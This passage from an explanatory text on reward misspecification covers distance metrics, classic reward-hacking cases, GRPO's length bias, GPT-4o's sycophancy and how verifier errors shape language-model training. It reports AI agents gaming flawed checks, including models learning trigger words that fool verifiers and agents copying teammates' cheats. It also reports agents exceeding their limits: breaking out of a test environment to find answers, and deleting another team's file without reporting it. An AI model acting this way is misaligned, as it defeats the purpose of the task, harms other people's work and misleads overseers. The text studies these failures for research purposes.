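where S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn at random. If someone has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards, the first term in the brackets cancels the potential of s′, the second cancels that of s, and the third removes the constant left over. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions, which ignores their scale, and converts it into a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart. A reversed sign gives a correlation of −1 and a distance of 1, the largest possible.

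STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of similar distances that also ignore how reward is divided among the possible results of a single action, as long as the average stays the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 1, where reversing a reward function's sign again gives a distance of 1 from the original.

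Suppose the taxi chooses endlessly between the slow road, the fast road and the wall, which score 5, 4 and −50. With only one situation and equal weight on each option, EPIC and this version of STARC give the same result. To compare two objectives, both subtract the average score from each option's score, scale the results to the same length, and take half the distance between them.

| Change to the scores | Plain distance | EPIC or STARC distance | Choice |
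|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to each | 5.2 | 0 | Slow road |
| Multiply by 100 | 4,990 | 0 | Slow road |
| Crash scored at −30 | 20.1 | 0.02 | Fast road |
| Sign of the crash term reversed | 100.5 | 0.996 | Wall |
| All signs reversed | 100.8 | 1 | Wall |

Dividing the original scores by a million before reversing them would reduce the plain distance to about 0.0001 but leave the EPIC and STARC distances at 1. In the third row the distance is only 0.02, although the taxi changes its road on every trip, because these distances track value loss and the taxi loses only 1 point a trip when the options range over 55 points.

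Gleave and colleagues prove that the value loss between two optimal policies is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, multiplied by a measure of the size of the rewards. This bound can be very loose. With test data spread evenly over every combination of two squares and an action in the grid world, K could be as high as 484. If γ = 0.99, 16K/(1 − γ) is then 774,400, before multiplying by the size of the rewards.

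Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means a large loss is possible. Their result covers partly trained agents as well as optimal ones. They argue that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss, and in their experiments STARC distances correlated more closely with worst-case loss.

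The stronger guarantee depends on knowing how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower limit on the loss in every environment. If the next situation is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so even reversing the reward causes no loss. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance within one environment, so its result may not hold if the environment changes. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's rules, so it is more suitable when an agent will work in a new one.

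Either method can measure how wrong a coded objective is only by comparing it with the intended objective, which researchers rarely have outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, since a large group of models that agree is more likely to be correct. This would help catch independent mistakes, but not a sign error in code shared by all the models, because they would still agree closely.

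## Objectives with a wrong weight, a wrong reference point or a missing term

An objective can misdirect the agent even when every sign in its formula is right and it ranks almost every behaviour correctly. An example is the reward model that scored 999 answers perfectly but gave the harmful one +10 instead of −10. The damage from that mistake depends on how hard the agent searches for high-scoring answers.

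Suppose the other 999 answers are worth between 0 and 10 points, spread evenly. An agent draws answers at random, scores each with the reward model and gives the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing the harmful one | Average coded score | Average intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.0 | −2.6 |
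| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The first few draws raise both scores, because the two objectives agree on nearly everything the agent is likely to find quickly. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, the coded score hardly changes, while the intended score falls from 8 to −10. A developer who watched only the coded score would think the extra search had made no difference.

The same thing can happen without a rare, badly scored answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward r into the true quality of an answer, q, and a spurious feature, s, that people's ratings happened to favour:

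r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where α is 0.9, q is the quality of an answer and s is how confident its tone is. Both q and s run from 0 to 1. Early in training, a good answer with a q of 0.9 beats a bad one with a q of 0.3 by 0.54 points on quality, and tone can add at most 0.1. Later, once training has narrowed q to between 0.85 and 0.95 for every answer the model considers, differences in quality are worth at most 0.09 points, so tone can outweigh them even though the weights haven't changed.

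### The boat race and the brick

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

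The assumption was reasonable given how people play. Someone trying to win passes the targets while going round the course, so a human player's high score probably does go with good racing. The agent had no initial tendency to follow the course, and random exploration could take it into the lagoon.

A bonus for finishing would not necessarily have fixed this. If the targets keep reappearing and later points count in full, the agent can earn more than any fixed bonus by staying in the lagoon long enough. The bicycle agent similarly collected progress rewards by riding in circles. Rewarding each target only once would have removed the incentive to loop. OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human players or giving it a very small amount of human feedback.

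A missing term made the boat circle. In a DeepMind experiment with a simulated robot arm, the designers had included the right term but measured it from the wrong place. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted the arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward for the finished stack alone taught it nothing, so they added shaping rewards for the stages in between:

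| Stage | How the program detected it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips would close inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks stacked | 1 |

While they were designing these rewards, one version of the agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when the brick turns over, even though the brick is still on the table. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would have avoided this, since that point stays on the table whichever way the brick lies.

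Another version held the brick without stacking it. To stack it, the arm would have had to lose the grasping reward shortly before the stacking reward began. With the values in the table, the coded objective still clearly favours stacking. An arm that holds the brick for 100 steps collects 25 points, while one that goes without reward for ten steps to complete the stack, then receives 1 point for each of the other 90, collects 90. An agent that keeps holding the brick has failed to search past a brief dip in reward, so the fault is in its search rather than in the objective.

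Popov and colleagues eventually trained arms that completed the stack in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. They also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards, which leaves a designer fewer terms to get wrong, if they started each attempt at a random point along a successful run. The arm then often began close to success, and the reward for a finished stack was enough.

### More capable agents and sudden changes

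The boat and the brick are single incidents, and neither shows what happens as an agent gets better. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine slightly wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each wrong reward, with the largest between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and scored the results with the intended reward.

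In five of the nine cases, the larger networks did worse by the intended measure, and in four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain size. The clearest example has cars joining a highway from a ramp. The intended objective was a short average journey time, but the coded one was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger ones stopped their car on the ramp and never merged.

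A hypothetical example shows how stopping can raise the average speed. If 20 cars all slow to 18 metres a second while one of them merges, the average is 18. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 20 metres a second, the average is 19, although the stopped car's passenger never arrives. Stopping was always the better policy by the coded measure, but the smaller networks hadn't found it. The robot's behaviour in the grid world jumped because a number in the objective changed, whereas here the objective stayed fixed and the jump came from the agent's ability.

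Grouping the nine cases by type suggests that weights are the more forgiving mistake:

| Type of error | Cases | Cases where larger networks did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Right concerns, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong measure, or a concern left out | 4 | 3 |
| Measured over too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to settle this, and some of the verdicts are debatable. One of the three weight errors that looked harmless, too small a penalty for jerky movement in Riverraid, did lower the intended reward when the researchers trained for longer instead of using a larger network. In the insulin task, on the other hand, the coded reward was based on the patient's health risk and the "true" reward on the patient's costs. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and many patients would not call that a failure.

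The experiments also suggest that checking whether the coded and intended rewards are correlated is an unreliable safeguard. The two were correlated in most cases, even for fully trained agents that were exploiting the difference between them. A high correlation, like a small average error, can hide large differences in a few situations.

Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had already approved. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

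### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually test a reward by training an agent on it, then adjust the numbers based on the agent's behaviour. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 experts surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way. Because this method tests a reward together with one learning algorithm and its settings, a reward that works in the test may fail with a different algorithm or different settings.

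The experiment measured this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The intended objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

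Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents ate. They then lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function kept the agent fed for over 230,000 training steps with one algorithm and 107 with another.

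They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 whose results allowed a comparison, 15 had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective of 1 point for each fed step, but 97% of the participants added something to it, and 53% made the more basic mistake of submitting a reward whose best policy failed in at least some layouts of the grid.

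One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Fed | 0.5 | 1 |

This sensible-looking ranking lets an agent collect about 0.5 points a step by standing at the water without ever eating. Suppose the food is three steps away. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty, earning 1.5 + 10 − 0.15 = 11.35 points in 16 steps. Staying at the water for that long would earn 8. If the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns 14.05 points in 28 steps, while staying earns 14. Many trips are unlucky, so the best policy at that distance is to stay at the water and go hungry. Testing the reward only with the food three steps away would miss this problem.

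Most participants said they chose their numbers by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Judging each state separately works for an agent that makes one decision, but it fails when the agent can return to a fairly good state as often as it likes, as the boat did.

### A divisor that lengthens wrong answers

A training formula can contain a wrong weight even when the reward is right. In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained with GRPO to solve problems by reasoning at length. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect and check its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that a divisor in GRPO's formula may explain part of the growth.

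GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward R with the group's average. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each token in that answer. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, the weight on a token is

before the fix: (R − average) / (standard deviation × length of the answer)

after the fix: (R − average) / constant

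Suppose a model gives four answers, two right and two wrong, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The constant in the last column is 1,000.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Right | 800 | +0.00125 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 200 | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong | 800 | −0.00125 | −0.0005 |

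The verifier scores both wrong answers 0, but the divisor makes the penalty on each token of the longer answer a quarter of that on the shorter one. Training therefore favours longer answers when the model can't solve a problem. The overall drop in size between the two columns doesn't matter, because a developer can offset it with a larger step size.

In theory, the divisor also favours shorter answers among the right ones, so it isn't obvious that answers should get longer overall. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some evidence that the increase comes from the wrong answers. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

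Liu and colleagues compared the two formulas by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At first, answers grew longer and the reward rose under both formulas, so some of the extra length was probably useful. Answers kept growing under the original formula after the reward began to level off, but stopped growing under the corrected one, Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned just as well and gave much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, so the bias in the original formula had mainly wasted computing time.

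The correction also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It triples the weights when one answer in eight is right (a standard deviation of 0.33), but only doubles them when four in eight are right (0.5).

The length divisor predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source versions of PPO, an earlier algorithm, and found the divisor in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of language-model training, where software packs text into blocks of equal length. The divisor has no important effect there because it is the same for every block, but it weights answers differently when their lengths vary.

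Some puzzling results with GRPO don't come from this bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong answers, and correcting the bias didn't change the pattern of results. *What Broke & Why* recommends the correction when answers keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

### An extra reward that made ChatGPT flatter its users

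In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The following month, OpenAI attributed this behaviour to several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

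The formula with α shows how this could happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the accurate answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.72. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.74. OpenAI's account gave no weights, so nobody outside the company can tell how small the added term was.

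OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had both gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update. The trial was likely to miss the same problem as the extra reward, because it measured whether people liked the answers and the reward measured something close to that.

### How often current agents exploit flawed tasks

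Reward hacking occurs when an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recalls that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A high score on the test measured skill only if the agents took it honestly.

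The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
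| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Taken literally, the request asks for free space but is missing a term that penalises deleting other people's work, which a human colleague would normally supply.

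Larger networks exploited the reward more in Pan and colleagues' experiments, but the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least in these scenarios. This is probably because the networks in those experiments learned only from one faulty reward, while developers train language models on many objectives, including some that discourage cheating. An able model can recognise an exploit and not use it. The rates depend on the scenarios, so 0.8% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in ordinary work.

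A small change in agents' instructions or surroundings can make them cheat far more often. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

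An agent working alone has to discover an exploit itself, but in a team that shares its work, only one member has to find it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since most agents copied it even when it was labelled as rejected.

### A sound objective that the agent learned wrongly

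An agent may pursue the wrong goal even though its reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

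The reward function contained no error. In every training level, reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same points, so the reward did not favour learning either one, and running right was apparently easier to learn. A programmed agent would have gone to the coin because it evaluates its objective at every decision.

An experimenter can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the coded objective.

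| Behaviour | Coded score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| The boat circles in the lagoon | Higher than for racing | The objective |
| The arm holds the brick and won't stack it | Lower than for stacking | The search |
| The CoinRun agent runs skilfully past the coin | Usually 0 | What the agent learned |

The last two rows both have a low score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. The arm got stuck in its training conditions, and more exploration there could help. The CoinRun agent had a nearly perfect record in training, and its fault appeared only when the researchers separated two things that had always occurred together. To find such a fault, experimenters have to test the agent in a situation that training left out, and they have to guess which one.

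Correcting the points and retraining would improve the boat's behaviour, but the CoinRun reward is already correct, so the training levels have to change instead. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

The researchers also had to rule out other explanations. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so they measured how often this happened when the coin was invisible. The agent might also have learned to run towards the wall beside the coin, but further tests favoured the explanation that it had learned to move right. Behaviour in a few situations is consistent with many possible goals, and a test can only eliminate some of them.

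The experimenter usually can't see a language-model agent's training reward, and the objective at hand is a written request. The agent that deleted the other team's file might have followed an incomplete request too literally, or it might have learned in training that only finishing counts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes an experiment that could help to distinguish these explanations. It plants exploits in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about the exploit. If an agent stops cheating once the prompt rules out the exploit, the original request was probably incomplete. If it continues, rewording the request won't be enough, and the developer has to change the training.

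## Rewards that are sometimes wrong in language-model training

The taxi program with a faulty crash score on one trip in twenty drove dangerously on those trips, while a learner that averaged the same scores never did. Like that learner, a language model trained with a verifier can average out many of the verifier's marking errors, but only if it can't learn to cause them.

A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. A verifier that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and a short set of unit tests may pass a program with a bug. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, a rule-based verifier for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used instead rejected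 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### Training on groups of answers

GRPO compares each answer's reward, here 1 or 0, with those of a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. Leaving out the division by length, the result is the answer's group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

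### One number for two kinds of error

Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or J. The average reward for any answer is FP + J × (the reward it should have had), so random errors multiply the correct reward by J and add a constant, FP. The constant disappears when the program subtracts the group average. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cancel J, because the observed rewards are still a mixture of ones and zeros and vary about as much as before.

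The table shows four verifiers marking a large group in which half the answers are right.

| | No errors | FP 0.2, FN 0.3 | FP 0.6, FN 0.5 | Fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that earn a reward | 100% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong answers that earn a reward | 0% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| J | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +1 | +0.50 | −0.10 | −1 |

With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones on average, but the gap is half as large. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, right answers earn slightly less. A fully reversed reward, like the one that ruined GPT-2's stories, has a J of −1 and trains the model at full strength in the wrong direction, but negating it gives a perfect verifier. A reward with J = 0 can't be repaired, because it contains no information about which answers are right.

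By this measure the rule-based checker for MATH-500 has a J of 0.90 and the language model 0.50.

### The law of motion

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict how a model's accuracy changes during training. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer to a question, η the step size and σ the standard deviation of the observed rewards, then

change in p per step = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

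J/σ is the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because a comparison requires both right and wrong answers in the group. The other is there because a given change in the model's weights moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near a half.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction.

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the right answers.
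- If J is 0, p has no steady direction. It only drifts, because chance gives some answers in each small group more rewards than others.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model learns the wrong answers.

The paper's title refers to the claim that a positive J affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. (Their printed formula for the change in speed inverts J, but this example is correct.) The estimate holds for the middle of training. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the law gives 2.1 times as many steps to cut wrong answers from 80% to 20%, but 5.7 times as many to cut them from 20% to 1%. When a model is nearly always right and the verifier is perfect, the rewards hardly vary, so a rare wrong answer gets a very large negative advantage. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers keeps the rewards varying,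 which makes that negative advantage much smaller.

A model can't start learning to answer a question if it never produces a correct answer for the rewards to strengthen. When training includes a KL penalty, the model settles where the effect of the rewards balances the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller J weakens the effect of the rewards but not the penalty, so reward errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

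### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the law by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then reversed some of the results at random. They trained with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and did five runs for each pair of error rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

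| FP | FN | J | Accuracy after 1,410 steps | Change in points | Starting speed in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 52% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −7% |

The last column is J/σ at the start of training, compared with training without errors. It assumes the model has the same 12.8% chance on every problem, which is a rough approximation.

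Training clearly changes direction at J = 0. The law also explains the gap between the two runs with J = 0.3. When most answers are wrong, rewards from a verifier that accepts only right answers are rare and stand out, whereas a reward is weak evidence of a right answer if the verifier also accepts 70% of the wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas predict that the run without false negatives would do better, and it did worse.

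The collapse in the last row was much faster than the law predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a failing model may write longer answers. The training software gives a reward of 0 to any answer it has to cut off, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

The experiment doesn't show whether a positive J affects only the speed of learning. All the runs with a positive J were still improving when they stopped, at different accuracies, and nobody knows whether they would have eventually reached the same accuracy.

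### How much random error models tolerate

Reversing a share f of the rewards makes both error rates equal to f, so J = 1 − 2f. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, about 4 points below the 75.85% it reached without errors. This fits the theory, as does the model's failure to learn at 50%, where J is 0.

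Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed it. J describes only the verifier, so it can't explain why one model tolerated more errors than another.

The law of motion does not fully explain even the success with Qwen. The researchers reversed the rewards for every answer to 40% of the questions, so J was −1 on those questions and 1 on the other 60%. Applied to each question separately, the law predicts that the model would learn the wrong answers to that 40%. The model probably did well because a sound method works on every question, while the wrong answers have little in common.

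The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within groups. In another study in the survey, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that some groups contain only right answers. If the verifier rejects all eight answers in such a group, their rewards are still equal, so their advantages are all zero. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is right.

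In a third study, random reward errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a KL penalty and removed GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training settings caused part of the loss.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can trigger or avoid a verifier's errors if they follow a pattern, but not if they occur at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, planting one error at a time in an otherwise correct verifier. The smaller model started at 20.6% accuracy and the larger one at 16.2%.

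| Planted error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
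| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False negatives that followed a pattern did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

False positives that follow a pattern are worse because a model can learn to produce them. Suppose any answer containing the word "python" earns 1 point, whether or not it is right, and other answers earn 1 point only if they are right. The word appears in 10% of the model's answers, and only 5% of those are right, while 22% of its other answers are right. The model can quickly change how often it writes code but gets better at arithmetic only slowly. Since answers with "python" earn 1 point and the others average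 0.22, training makes the word more common.

| Answers with "python" | Average reward | Accuracy | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 20% | 12% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 14% | 55% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 5% | 100% | 0 |

A developer who measured the verifier before training would find a J of 0.88, better than in most of the coding runs. J never becomes negative, yet accuracy falls all the way. Rad and colleagues' law allows the error rates to change over time, but it assumes that the verifier treats all wrong answers alike. Here the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, and the model learns to give it.

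The real models wrote Python-like code that was never run, followed by an invented output, rather than simply inserting the rewarded word. When the word was "Certainly", they put it before their ordinary working. This didn't make the working worse, but once every answer contained the word, every answer received a reward, so all the advantages were 0 and learning stopped early.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

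| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The trigger phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Answers containing "Let me verify" were just as likely to be bad, but the phrase was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the false rewards could make it common. The trigger "python" likewise did not harm an instruction-tuned model that never wrote the word.

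Models also exploit a trigger only if it earns more reward than doing the task. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models didn't exploit it. When it earned one 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps. Qwen may have returned to doing the arithmetic because getting it right about 85% of the time earns slightly more reward than a trigger that works 80% of the time.

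Making a verifier stricter can make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the accepted range from the verifier that accepted nearly right answers, so that it tolerated errors in only one direction. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but final accuracy fell, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

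Using a correct verifier on one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Whether ordinary verifiers have such triggers

Language models used as judges often give wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge that tended to accept answers starting with a phrase typical of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

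Unit tests may be safer, at least for small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. But the two sets of runs ended only 0.20 points apart on new tasks.

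Zhang attributes this to the model never learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of false positives stayed level from the first steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same faulty programs. A weak test for one task lets through a mistake specific to that task, so there was no general trick like "python" to learn. The runs lasted 400 steps, and a larger model might still find such a trick.

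### Random rewards that raised scores

A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of 0, so a model shouldn't learn anything from it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 |
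| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding a particular wrong answer should have been harmful, because right answers never earned a reward and some wrong ones did. This made J, the reward rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, negative. The same rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo 2 models, and some of those models got worse.

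The model's low starting score makes the gain look more puzzling than it is. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a training method should at least beat what better prompting can achieve without training. Much of the gain therefore came from ability that the model already had but didn't show under its default prompt. Researchers still disagree about how uninformative rewards could bring out that ability.

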